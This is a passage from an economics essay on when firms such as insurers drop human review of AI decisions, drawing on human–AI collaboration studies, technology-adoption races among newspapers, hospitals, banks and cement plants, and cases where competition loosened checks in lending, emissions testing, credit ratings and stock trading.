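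These experiments used AI that is now outdated. As AI improves, human review should make results worse on more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews. Average accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. A claims handler who wrongly delays four small payments but stops one ruinous refusal lowers the accuracy rate, yet may still be worth the wages.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback, by 0.12, and worse when they didn't, by 0.17. The uncertainty is large, and no study directly compared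 giving feedback with withholding it, so the difference may have other causes.

If feedback does help, insurers have a problem, because a handler who approves a wrongful refusal hears about it only if the customer appeals. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in the queue as a basis for pay. Insurers could also use these errors to show reviewers what they had missed.

People may also give the AI's answer too much weight when it repeats what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. Suppose a handler initially thinks a claim is as likely to be valid as not, and a weather record raises that estimate to 80%. The AI uses the same record and also estimates 80%. If the handler treats this as independent evidence, the handler's estimate rises to 94%, though nobody has learned anything new. When people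 and AI rely on mostly the same information, the model predicts that a firm should move directly from people working alone to AI working alone.

When people and AI judge separately, their mistakes can offset each other. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. This suggests that an insurer's claims handlers would be more useful as reviewers if they judged a claim before seeing the AI's decision, though that would take longer than signing off a summary.

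### Hurried reviewers and rare errors

A claims handler may check hundreds of summaries a week and find only a few errors. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the meta-analysis had people work through 30 cases in one session. If the AI made a mistake in 1% of cases, about 74% of participants would see no mistakes. That is too short to test whether people stay alert for rare errors. At that error rate, each person would have to review 1,000 cases to see ten errors on average.

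*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners who get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The research was observational, and the applications came from people rather than AI. Still, claims handlers under the same time pressure could easily do the same, approving more and reading less.

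A firm may not notice that its handlers are catching a smaller share of errors. Suppose they check 10,000 claims, 1% contain errors, and they catch half. They correct 50 errors and miss 50. The number of claims then doubles, handlers have half as long for each one, and the share of errors they catch falls to 30%. They now correct 60 errors and miss 140. The firm's records show more corrections, but the number of errors that reach customers has nearly tripled.

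A firm can also use AI to do the checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that reviewed drafts by another AI. Under its instructions, looking up one line counted as 3 minutes lost and missing an error as 10 hours lost, so checking every line saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the reviewer looked up just one line, it picked the one with the planted error 32% of the time, while a random choice would have found it 15% of the time. Checking one well-chosen line can therefore be useful even when checking every line isn't worth the time, though the test doesn't show whether hurried people choose as well.

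### Car loans without an underwriter

Full automation did better than people in a field experiment on car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) used 140,000 loan applications randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit each, and their default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms.

Insurers usually automate simple cases and leave the difficult ones to people. In this experiment, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people did much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so part of the algorithm's advantage may come from the underwriters' incentives rather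 than a lack of skill.

The experiment compares human underwriting with full automation. It had no group in which underwriters checked the algorithm's decisions before they took effect, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing human review. Such a group might have done better than either, or it might have overturned some of the algorithm's good decisions.

The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, so borrowers paid for some of the extra profit. *When Models Fail*, a study of car lending during the COVID-19 pandemic, finds that lenders differ widely in how much of their underwriting they automate, so not all of them seem convinced by automation.

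### An experiment on both questions

Students in the racing experiments, who pressed a space bar for about $20, were in a different position from a firm such as an insurer. A firm has lawyers, shareholders and a reputation, and several people usually have to agree before it drops a check. None of the experiments on racing or on reviewers included both rivals and reviewers, so they can't show whether competition makes firms remove a check that still catches many errors or one that has become useless.

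A better experiment would combine the two. Managers from insurance companies could each run an invented insurer whose AI makes fewer mistakes every year, and decide when to stop paying for review. Their profits could follow the earlier example, in which the only firm to have removed review earns 18 a year. In some games, the rules would bar the rival from ever removing review. In others, the rival could remove it at any time, and each manager would see the other's move and could respond at once. The models predict that the first removal will come in year 6.6 if the rival can't remove review and in year 2.0 if it can. Any gap between the two sets of games would measure preemption, because nothing else would differ.

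Real reviewers would check the claims, so that the managers had to weigh how many errors people actually catch. The experimenters would plant errors in 10% of claims for some reviewers and 1% for others, and give them either one minute or five minutes per claim. At the 1% rate, 50 reviewers checking 1,000 claims each would see about 500 errors in total, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 40% if the reviewers don't differ too much. At five minutes per claim, each reviewer would need about 83 hours, so this part would be easier to run in an insurer's ordinary claims queue than in a laboratory.

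Each wrongly refused claim would take money from another participant, who plays the customer. In half of the games, the insurer would have to repay that money. Comparing the two halves would show whether managers racing to remove human review slow down when they have to pay for the harm.

A regulator could run a version with real firms. It could let one insurer drop human review of small claims whenever it liked, but make its rivals wait two years to do the same in some regions, chosen at random. If the insurer dropped review sooner in the regions where its rivals didn't have to wait, that would be direct evidence of preemption.

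## What the spread of earlier technologies shows about rivalry

Without a field experiment of that kind, the best evidence from real firms comes from technologies that have already spread. Economists have compared when newspapers, hospitals, banks and cement plants adopted new equipment to see whether rivals made them adopt sooner. None of this equipment removed human review, but its buyers faced a similar choice between paying a high price early and waiting for a lower one while a rival might act first.

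### What adoption dates can't show on their own

Preemption is hard to detect from adoption dates because it responds to a threat that may never materialize. If a hospital buys a scanner early and no other hospital follows, the purchase may have kept a rival out, or there may never have been a rival. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, point out that researchers can't observe the threat. If they also lack data on costs and profits, they can hardly tell when the hospital would have bought the scanner without the threat.

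Many of these studies use hazard models, which estimate how likely a firm that hasn't yet adopted a technology is to do so in the next quarter or year. The models also estimate how much that likelihood changes with the firm's size, the number of its rivals and the share of those rivals that have already adopted the technology.

A hazard model can show firms adopting a technology soon after their rivals even when no firm is reacting to another. Suppose a new AI model makes half as many errors as the previous one. One insurer drops human review in March, and a second, which takes longer to test the model, drops it in June. Both insurers were responding to the new model. A local boom or a change in the law can produce the same pattern. A firm may also learn from a rival's experience that a technology works and adopt it without feeling any competitive pressure.

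### Two newspapers in one town

In the early 1960s, American newspapers began replacing their letterpresses with offset presses, which printed sharper pictures and so pleased advertisers. In 1972 an offset press for a mid-sized paper cost about $1.2 million, roughly a tenth of its yearly revenue. *The Adoption of Offset Presses in the Daily Newspaper Industry* (Genesove, 1999) follows the change from 1964, when about 6% of papers used offset, to 1977, when two-thirds did. The data cover 1,232 papers with no local competitor, 124 papers in 62 duopolies, and 193 markets where one firm owned both papers.

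Small papers usually switched to offset presses first, because the early ones were too slow for large print runs. A paper with ten times the circulation of another adopted about six years later. In a typical duopoly, the smaller paper had a little under half the larger one's circulation, so on size alone it should have adopted about two years earlier, but it adopted about four years later (p = 0.07).

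Genesove argues that the larger paper had more to lose from coming second. If the two papers together earned more when the larger one went first, the larger would pay more than the smaller to do so. Readers also have habits, so a small paper that bought the same press later might not win back the readers it had lost. The table compares preemption's predictions with the results.

| Comparison | Prediction if the larger paper preempts | Result |
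|---|---|---|
| Larger duopoly paper and a monopoly paper of the same size | The duopoly paper adopts earlier | They adopt at about the same time |
| Smaller duopoly paper and a monopoly paper of the same size | The duopoly paper adopts later | It adopts about five years later |
| Paper whose rival has already adopted | Less likely to adopt | Much less likely |
| Paper whose rival has closed | Less likely to adopt | Less likely, but the evidence is weak |

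The first row is a problem for the theory. If the threat from a rival had hurried the larger paper, it should have adopted before a similar paper without a rival. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lead of nine months.

Smaller papers may also have been slow because they feared closing. The number of duopoly markets halved during the period, and a paper that expected to close had little reason to buy a press that could last for decades. Genesove tested this by looking at papers whose rival had closed. If this fear had held them back, they should have become more willing to invest once they had the market to themselves. They seem to have become less willing, but the result is significant only at the 13% level, and only after allowing for whether a paper in the same market had already adopted. A lack of cash may also have slowed smaller papers, but Genesove could not yet test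 this.

Even a firm result for the surviving newspapers would not prove preemption. A newspaper without a rival has nobody to preempt or to take readers from, and having no readers to take would be enough to slow its investment. The second newspaper's slow adoption is equally ambiguous evidence, because the follower adopts late both in Reinganum's model, where firms fix their adoption dates in advance, and in Fudenberg and Tirole's race.

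### Separating preemption from business stealing

To separate the two, economists can estimate what a technology earned and cost each firm, then calculate when the firms would have adopted it under different conditions. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI* (Schmidt-Dengler, 2006) did this for MRI scanners in American hospitals. Schmidt-Dengler used differences in when hospitals bought a scanner, how many competitors they had and how much local demand there was to estimate the profits and costs in a timing game like those of the earlier models.

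Competition substantially changed the hospitals' adoption dates and combined profits. Most of the change came from business stealing, and a small but statistically significant share came from preemption. In the example with two racing insurers, though, preemption caused about two-thirds of the acceleration. The hospitals seem to have acted more like firms with fixed dates, perhaps because they planned such large purchases well ahead and could not react quickly to one another.

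The result depends on the model's assumptions about why hospitals buy scanners. If some bought them for prestige, or because their doctors wanted them, a model that infers profits from purchase dates would wrongly count these motives as profit. What people call an arms race may also involve no preemption, because hospitals could buy scanners to compete for patients without caring who was first. *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships*, a study of the Japanese scanner market, notes that hospitals adopt new technology to attract patients and may duplicate expensive machines as a result.

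Gil and colleagues devised a test for preemption in the spread of American drive-in movie theaters after the Second World War. A second theater would be unprofitable in a small market, and rivals will enter a large market whatever the first theater does, so opening early can deter or delay a rival only in a mid-sized market. Preemption should therefore lead to earlier openings mainly in mid-sized markets, while ordinary profit-seeking should make early openings steadily more common as markets grow.

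Gil and colleagues measured market size by the share of days with temperatures between 25 and 35 degrees Celsius. Cold weather closed outdoor theaters but did not directly change the cost of building one. A drive-in opened between 1945 and 1949 in 15% of the 2,713 counties in their data, and by 1957 in 74%. The chance of an early opening did not rise steadily with the share of warm days, but the long-run number of theaters did. Very warm counties were therefore good places for a drive-in, and a lack of customers can't explain the pattern of early openings.

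Gil and colleagues then compared the theaters' estimated behavior with what would have happened if owners could have committed to their plans in advance. This resembles the earlier comparison between racing insurers and insurers with fixed dates. According to Compass Lexecon's *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (2026), which summarizes the published version, preemption increased early openings by up to 40% in mid-sized markets. This raised the cost of entry by 5% and lowered the firms' expected value by 1%. The 2024 draft had put the increase at up to 50% and found that preemption did not change the long-run number of theaters.

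### Banks that followed their rivals

Banks have long used machines for work that staff used to do. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, applied a hazard model to the adoption of cash machines in the United States. Larger banks were more likely to adopt them in a given period, as were banks in more concentrated local markets, where a few banks held most of the business. Hannan and McDowell (1987) also found that a bank became more likely to adopt cash machines after its rivals had.

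Banks' faster adoption in concentrated markets fits preemption, since a bank with few rivals can hope to hold one of them off. Their response to rivals' adoption fits it less well. In the two-firm race, the follower waits once the leader moves, as apparently happened among newspapers. The banks instead seem to have hurried to catch up, like the insurer that drops human review only because it is losing customers to a faster competitor.

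Customers value cash machines more when they can find one in many places. Genesove cites a study by Saloner and Shepard that also found faster adoption in states with more concentrated banking. They attributed it to this network effect, because a bank with a large market share keeps more of the benefit each new machine creates. An insurer's customers do not benefit in this way when it handles more claims without review, so a more concentrated insurance market need not remove review faster.

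Sharma's *Behind the Diffusion Curve* reexamined the adoption of cash machines and found that market concentration made a bank more likely to adopt, but only while few banks in its market had the machines. A larger share of rivals that had already adopted made adoption more likely at all times. Market structure therefore mattered most while a bank could still get ahead of its rivals, as expected in a preemption race, though the network effect could also be strongest then. Sharma warns that earlier methods could lead to wrong conclusions about some influences on adoption because they ignored that researchers knew only the period in which a bank adopted, not the exact date.

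A lead in cash machines seems to have benefited banks for a while. *Rewards to Investors in Innovative Information Technology Applications* followed 2,534 American banks from 1971 to 1983. Banks that installed cash machines between 1971 and 1973 gained market share and kept it for a long time, while those that adopted them between 1974 and 1979 gained none. But the machines may not have caused all of this growth, because Sharma found that banks with fast-growing deposits were more likely to introduce them.

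Research on early movers can also miss the ones that failed. Hoppe describes work by Golder and Tellis on 50 product markets that included failed pioneers, which made up almost half of the pioneers in the sample. Late movers did better on average. An insurer that looked only at surviving pioneers would overestimate what it could gain by dropping human review before its rivals.

The spread of online banking shows in more detail how banks respond to rivals. Hernández-Murillo, Llobet and Fuentes (2008), in *Strategic Online-Banking Adoption*, followed 4,103 American banks that had no website for transactions at the start of 2003. For each bank, they calculated the share of its rivals' deposits held by banks that already offered online banking, giving more weight to the places where the bank did more of its own business.

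Of the banks whose rivals had mostly gone online by 2003, 62% did the same by the end of 2006, compared with 44% of the banks whose rivals mostly had not. The second group contained only 98 banks. The hazard model gives a more reliable estimate because it allows for bank size, finances and local conditions. When the share of rivals' deposits held by online banks was 10 percentage points higher, a bank's chance of adopting in a given quarter was almost half a percentage point higher. About 5% of banks adopted each quarter, so this is a relative increase of roughly one-tenth.

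Hernández-Murillo and colleagues tested whether conditions shared by banks in the same market had produced this result, and found no sign that they had. They conclude that one bank's adoption leads others to adopt and that preemption is not the main effect, because preemption would make banks less likely to adopt once their rivals had. But almost half of the country's banks had already gone online when the study's data begin. Any race to be first had largely ended by then, and the remaining banks, nearly all of them small, could only decide how soon to follow.

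Online banking spread more slowly in concentrated markets, whereas cash machines had spread faster there. The online banking estimate sometimes lost statistical significance when the researchers defined local markets differently. Since the pattern differed even between two technologies in the same industry and country, it would be unwise to use market concentration alone to predict how quickly insurers will remove human review.

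### Markets with many rivals

Studies of markets with many firms have found little preemption. Hoppe describes a study by Karshenas and Stoneman of the spread of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain. The study tested for two effects of the kind that models of racing firms rely on: a stock effect, in which adopting becomes less profitable as more firms adopt, and an order effect, in which a firm's profit depends on its place in the order of adoption. It found little evidence of either, but a firm's size and expectations played a significant role.

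Genesove objects that this was a poor test of rivalry between a few firms, because the markets in the study averaged about a hundred firms. The result still applies to industries with many small firms, where the earlier models also predict no preemption. Expectations about future technology may matter there instead. Hoppe cites research by Weiss showing that printed circuit board makers were less likely to adopt the current technology when they were uncertain about future progress. A small insurer unsure how good the next AI model will be might likewise keep its claims handlers, whatever its competitors do.

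In the cement industry, having many rivals slowed the adoption of precalciner kilns, which cut energy use by 25 to 35% by heating the raw materials before they enter the main kiln. Macher, Miller and Osborne (2017), in *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, studied 460 older kilns in the United States from 1973 to 2013. Owners replaced 144 of them with precalciner kilns, closed 244 and were still running 72 at the end.

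The average kiln had about 20 competing plants nearby and a 1.8% chance of being replaced in any year. The estimates imply that two more rivals would have lowered that chance to about 1.4% or 1.5%. Macher and colleagues attribute this to scale. A new kiln costs about the same however much cement the plant sells, and a plant with more rivals sells less, so the fuel savings may never cover the cost.

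A region with high profits may attract both more plants and more new kilns, which could hide some of the reduction in adoption that competition causes. Macher and colleagues therefore used the number of plants nearby 20 years earlier. Kilns last for decades, so the earlier number helps predict the current one, but it should be less related to current profits. The published version, Macher, Miller and Osborne (2021), reports the same pattern: owners were more likely to adopt when they had few nearby competitors, fuel was expensive and local demand was strong.

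In the study's theory, competition can still speed up the first adoptions through preemption, even if it reduces the number of plants that eventually adopt. The data showed no strong preemption effect, and being close to an early adopter made little difference to a plant's decision. Macher and colleagues suggest that each plant had so many rivals that no single one mattered much. They note that the studies supporting preemption looked at monopolies and oligopolies.

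Scale could slow the removal of human review in the same way. Suppose an insurer must spend $600,000 a year on testing its software before it can safely drop review, and dropping it saves $3 per claim after paying for errors. The insurer needs at least 200,000 claims a year to cover the cost of testing. If ten equal insurers share three million claims, each has 300,000, which is enough, but if twenty share them, each has only 150,000 and does better to keep its handlers. A small insurer could avoid this problem by buying tested software for a fee per claim, and one that skipped testing could drop review whatever its size.

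Competition also made cement producers more likely to close an old kiln without replacing it. Human review could disappear similarly if insurers that keep it lose money and leave the market. The share of claims that a person checks would then fall even if none of the remaining insurers changed its process.

### Telling firms about their rivals

An experiment can avoid the problem of shared conditions by randomly choosing which firms learn about their rivals. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 3,000 Italian firms how many similar companies used robots and AI, then told a random half the true figures. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?*, 93% of the firms had underestimated the use of at least one of these technologies, often by a wide margin.

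Of the firms that received the figures for robots, 44.3% planned to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of firms that did not receive them. Cullen and colleagues estimate that a firm's planned adoption rises by 0.7 percentage points for each additional percentage point in the share of rivals it expects to adopt. This is close to what drives a race, where each firm acts because it expects others to act.

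For AI, the information had no significant effect, though the study can't rule out a modest one. About half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, and their guesses about rivals had been more accurate, so they had less to learn. So it would be a mistake to apply the robot result directly to AI, let alone to human review.

It is also unclear why the firms changed their plans. News that many similar companies use robots is both a warning about competition and evidence that robots are profitable. UCLA Anderson Review favors the competitive explanation, and reports that the firms most likely to respond were those with high profit margins, which usually face little direct competition. The researchers recorded plans but did not check whether the firms bought anything.

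### How large preemption has been

Of the studies here, only those of scanners and drive-ins estimate the effect of preemption separately, and both estimates are fairly small overall. Preemption made up a minor part of the effect of competition on hospitals. It led many drive-ins to open earlier in the markets where it mattered most, but cost the owners only about 1% of their firms' value. In the insurer example, moving from fixed dates to a race lowers the average value of the two firms by 13%. That probably overstates the effect in most real markets, because the example combines a valuable lead with instant reactions and decisions that can't be reversed.

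A firm with a strong motive to preempt its rivals may also hold back for other reasons. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to preempt new entrants and could innovate at lower cost, yet they innovated later than the entrants did. New drives would have taken sales from their older ones, which explains at least 51% of the gap in timing. An insurer that charges more for personal service could hesitate to drop human review for the same reason, and a new company with no such service to protect could drop it first.

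The evidence is stronger for competitive pressures other than the race to be first. Banks followed rivals in adopting new technology, and hospitals' ability to take patients from one another affected when they bought scanners. If insurers behave the same way, rivalry will affect when they remove human review mostly through the customers they win or lose, and less through attempts to be first.

### Why a machine is an imperfect stand-in

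Buying a machine commits a firm more than dropping human review does. Offset presses last 15 to 40 years, and a newspaper that has bought one can't easily get its money back. An insurer that still has its claims handlers can restore review within days, so preemption should be weaker here than it was with presses.

Insurers can also react much faster than newspapers, which needed about two years to install a press. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms that react quickly may either race or both wait. Genesove dismissed the possibility that newspapers would both wait, because installation took so long, but two insurers that can change their claims rules overnight could do so.

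New machines were also easier to notice than the removal of human review. Readers saw sharper photographs, and customers walked past their bank's cash machine. Researchers could also find out when firms adopted each technology, because a trade yearbook listed the newspapers that used offset printing and bank regulators asked every bank whether its website handled transactions. No such record exists for human review, which an insurer can drop without telling anyone, so economists would struggle to detect preemption afterward. Insurance regulators could create a record by asking each insurer every quarter which claims a person still checks before the insurer pays or refuses them.

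The technologies also differed in how they changed what customers got. Offset presses improved a newspaper's pictures but raised its spending on paper and ink by about 10%. Online banking added a service and left the branches open. Removing human review makes a service cheaper and faster but may make it less accurate. The precalciner kiln may be the closest match in this respect, because it cut costs without improving the product. Having many rivals slowed the kiln's adoption.

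None of these studies measured harm to outsiders, because early adoption caused little. A drive-in that opened two years too soon mostly cost its owner money. If rivalry made an insurer drop review of 100,000 yearly claims one year too soon, customers would lose $140,000 at the $1.40 per claim assumed earlier, even if errors did not spread. Estimates of the firm's value would not include those losses, so preemption that looks minor to insurers could still matter to the people they insure. Credit scoring, which let lenders decide on loans without an officer's judgment, is a closer precedent for such harm than presses or kilns.

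## Industries where competition loosened checks

### Loan decisions by score

Until the 1990s, a loan officer usually judged each application for a small-business loan. Banks already used credit scores to estimate how likely consumers were to repay loans, but they thought businesses differed too much for a formula. Analysts then found that the owner's personal credit history predicted well whether a small business would repay. In 1995 Fair, Isaac and Company introduced its first scoring model for small businesses, built from more than 5,000 applications to 17 large banks. The company became the largest seller of such models.

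Banks faced a similar choice with credit scores, which are much simpler than modern AI systems. They could have an officer weigh the score along with the rest of the application, or approve and reject applications by score alone, with no human review.

Akhavein, Frame and White (2001), in *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, studied when 95 large American banking organizations began scoring small-business loans. Nine started in 1994 or earlier, nine in 1995, 28 in 1996 and nine in the first half of 1997. The jump in 1996 came just after the Fair, Isaac model went on sale, which explains it at least as well as competition does.

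Market concentration had almost nothing to do with when banks adopted. Akhavein and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of the banks' market shares, so ten equal banks give an index of 0.1 and two give 0.5. Their main model showed no relationship between the index and timing (p = 0.9996). In a second model, an index 0.1 higher was associated with adopting about four months later, with a margin of error of about nine months either way. Size mattered more. A bank with twice the assets of another waited about 13% less time, though this result is only marginally significant (p = 0.06). In the published version, Akhavein, Frame and White (2005) report that banks with more branches adopted earlier.

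Cash machines, by contrast, spread faster in concentrated markets, and Hernández-Murillo and colleagues found that banks moved online sooner when their rivals had done so. Local rivalry may also have affected scoring without showing up in the study by Akhavein and colleagues. A large bank operates in many local markets, and averaging them hides the places where it has only one serious competitor. The study also didn't measure whether a bank's rivals had adopted scoring, and it dated the first use of scores, which could come years before the bank took the decision away from its officers.

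There is also good reason to expect rivalry to matter little here, because most banks bought their scores from the same few vendors. A bank gains little by being first if its competitors can order the same product the following month.

### What happened to the loans

Berger, Frame and Miller (2002), in *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit*, matched the same survey with records of individual loans from 1995 to 1997. About half of the banks that scored loans under $100,000 used the scores to approve or reject applications automatically. The study distinguishes "rules" banks, which bought their scores and used them to set loan terms and decide applications, from "discretion" banks, which did none of these things and treated the score as one piece of information among several.

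The table shows how each kind of bank differed from banks without scoring, after three years of using scores for loans under $100,000.

| | Rules banks | Discretion banks |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business loans as a share of assets | 106% higher | Somewhat higher, but not statistically significant |
| Interest rate above that on government debt | 0.37 points higher | 1.99 points higher |
| Risk, as rated by the bank itself | Higher | Lower |

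Rules banks seem to have lent to riskier businesses that would otherwise have been refused. A bank that doesn't pay for an officer's time can profit from loans that were previously too small or too doubtful to be worth making. Berger and colleagues attribute the high interest rates at discretion banks to the expense of using both the score and an officer. The riskier lending was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the new borrowers would have repaid and had no other source of credit.

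Loans between $100,000 and $250,000 are a useful comparison because only one bank in the 1997 sample approved or rejected them automatically. For these loans, scoring was associated with lower risk and slightly lower interest rates, and it didn't change the amount of lending. Having a score seems to have improved loan officers' judgment.

These estimates use data from at most 56 banks in any year, and the banks rated the risk of their own loans. *The Surprising Use of Credit Scoring in Small Business Lending* (Berger, Cowan and Frame, 2009) comes closer to measuring defaults. It uses a 2005 survey of 299 community banks (those with assets of up to $1 billion). For loans under $50,000, 138 of these banks used credit scores, but only 29 used them to approve or reject applications automatically, and those 29 allowed some exceptions.

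On average, 1.6% of the community banks' business loans were at least 90 days overdue or had stopped earning interest. Banks that used scores had about the same share of these bad loans as banks that didn't, and banks that automated the decision had a slightly lower share. Scoring was also associated with about 9% more small lending, but apparently only at banks where officers still made the decisions. The pattern was nearly the opposite at large banks, where those that decided by rules expanded the most and took more risk.

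The bad-loan rate is weak evidence that removing the loan officer was safe, because it covers all business lending, while automatic decisions were mostly for loans under $50,000. If automatic loans made up a tenth of a bank's lending and went bad at twice the earlier rate of 1.6%, the overall rate would rise only to 1.76%.

A decade after large banks began to automate loan decisions, most community banks still had a loan officer make them. Community banks often compete by knowing their borrowers personally, and they would have lost that advantage by removing the officer.

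### Mortgage lending before 2008

Subprime loans, which go mainly to borrowers with weak credit histories, rose from 9% to 20% of new American mortgages between 2000 and 2006. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) examines how lenders' standards changed during the boom, using more than 50 million applications. It first uses the individual applications to adjust for changes in who was applying, then compares denial rates across 387 metropolitan areas, controlling for local incomes, unemployment, house prices and how often lenders sold their loans to investors.

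Denial rates fell more where applications grew faster and where more lenders competed. Existing lenders also lowered their standards when new ones entered the local market. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that competition forced them to, since the newcomers often had cheaper funding. Seriously overdue loans later rose most sharply in the areas where applications had grown fastest.

The evidence on the entry of new lenders is less settled than the evidence on growth. An earlier version of the paper (Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan, 2008) emphasizes the arrival of large new lenders. The abstract of the published version (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) attributes the looser standards to growing demand for loans and doesn't mention entry.

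A lender's denial rate can fall even if the lender examines every application as carefully as before, because it may be accepting more risk. Some lenders did drop a check in these years, though, by offering "stated-income" loans, for which they took the borrower's word about earnings.

Lenders' checks affect one another because rejected applicants apply elsewhere. Suppose ten lenders each receive 100 applicants, ten of whom would default. If nine lenders reject every applicant who would default and the tenth accepts everyone, the tenth lends to its own 100 applicants and the 90 the others rejected, and more than half of its borrowers default. If no lender checks, only ten of each lender's 100 borrowers default. Dropping the check would therefore ruin the first lender to do it but cost the last one far less.

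Lenders in this position would rather not be the first to loosen checks, but once a few have done so, the rest have less to fear from following. A newcomer with cheap funding, or one that sells its loans to investors, can best afford to go first. A boom also makes checks less valuable, because it brings in many first-time applicants whom no other lender has rejected. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues consider their results consistent with theories in which lenders with different information about borrowers take more risks in a boom.

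The first insurer to stop reviewing small claims could attract customers who plan to commit fraud. Those customers would spread out across insurers again as competitors did the same.

### Garages that test their own customers' cars

New York State requires car owners to have their vehicles' emissions tested at licensed private garages, which charge a fixed price. A garage earns far more from repairs than from tests, and an owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the following year. Mechanics can illegally help a polluting car pass, for example by erasing the fault codes stored in its computer just before the test.

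In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other stations from 2007 to 2010. They estimated how a station's pass rate changed with each additional rival within 0.2 miles, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighborhood.

| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
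|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Older stations | +0.07 points |
| Luxury cars | No significant change |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | No increase |

Since 7% of cars fail, a 0.09-point increase in the pass rate means that an extra rival leads to passes for about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival has about three times the average effect, and pass rates appear to keep rising until there are about six rivals.

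The comparisons within the table make this the most convincing study of the group. Fleet stations, such as those run by police departments and utilities, have no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The test rules also make cheating much easier for cars built before 2001, and only those cars passed more often where stations had more rivals. If areas with more stations had cleaner cars, newer models should have passed more often there too.

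Bennett and colleagues say that new stations lead the move toward leniency, but their estimates support this only in crowded markets. A new station with no rivals nearby had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an older one's. New stations became more lenient than older ones only when they had at least five rivals, and the average station had fewer than two.

Sweden designed its inspection market to weaken the incentive to cheat, but competition seems to have loosened checks there too. Habte and Holm (2017), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, analyzed 22.5 million inspections from 2010 to 2015 and found that inspectors were more lenient in highly competitive markets. The published version, Habte and Holm (2022), uses the same data.

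Competition made inspections in both countries less strict, but inspectors kept their jobs and went on signing certificates. The studies measure how lenient stations were, and don't show whether any station became lenient early to get ahead of a rival.

### A third rating agency

Credit rating agencies check how likely a company is to repay its bonds. The company usually pays for the rating, but investors rely on it. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business, and then a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor.

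A 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn compared industries by how much of the credit rating market Fitch had gained after its entry. Where Fitch had gained more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. Bennett and colleagues cite the study as an example of competition producing less accurate information.

Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, however. Bae, Kang and Wang argued in 2015 that lasting differences between industries explained the pattern, and once they controlled for these, they found no sign that competition from Fitch had inflated ratings. The emissions studies are stronger evidence because Bennett and colleagues could compare stations that needed customers with stations that didn't.

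### Stock orders without a check

Only members of a stock exchange, usually brokers, can send it orders. Other traders use a member's access, and the member has to settle their trades if they can't pay. Brokers therefore normally ran each order through software that looked for obvious mistakes, such as an absurd price or an extra zero, and checked that the customer had enough credit.

These checks took a few thousandths of a second or less, which most investors would never notice. But high-speed traders make money by reaching a price before anyone else, so even a tiny delay could lose them a trade. Some brokers began letting these traders send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code, bypassing the broker's checks. The broker saw the trades only afterward. People in the industry called this unfiltered or "naked" access, and the research firm Aite Group estimated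 in 2009 that it accounted for 38% of US stock trading.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. It would place $720 million of orders in two minutes. The broker would be responsible for the resulting trades, and if the broker failed, the losses could spread to other firms. Smaller accidents had already happened. In 2009 Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it went far over its credit limit.

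A broker that kept its checks risked losing its fastest customers to one that didn't. Yet traders as a group gained little from dropping the checks, because traders benefit from arriving before others. If every broker's check takes one millisecond, orders reach the exchange in the same sequence as they would without checks. A trader who avoids the check gains speed at another's expense, which makes this a clear case of business stealing. It wasn't much of a preemption race, since the first broker to offer unfiltered access couldn't stop or delay others from doing the same.

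The SEC banned the practice in November 2010 with its market access rule, which took full effect during 2011. A broker that gives customers access to an exchange must now block orders that exceed a preset credit limit or look like errors before they reach the market. With limited exceptions, the broker, not the customer, must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that they meet the rule.

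Brokers still competed on speed after the SEC's market access rule, but they did it by making the required checks faster. Technology firms began selling specialized hardware that could check an order in millionths of a second or less. The rule did not guarantee that every firm's checks worked. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million in its first case under the rule.

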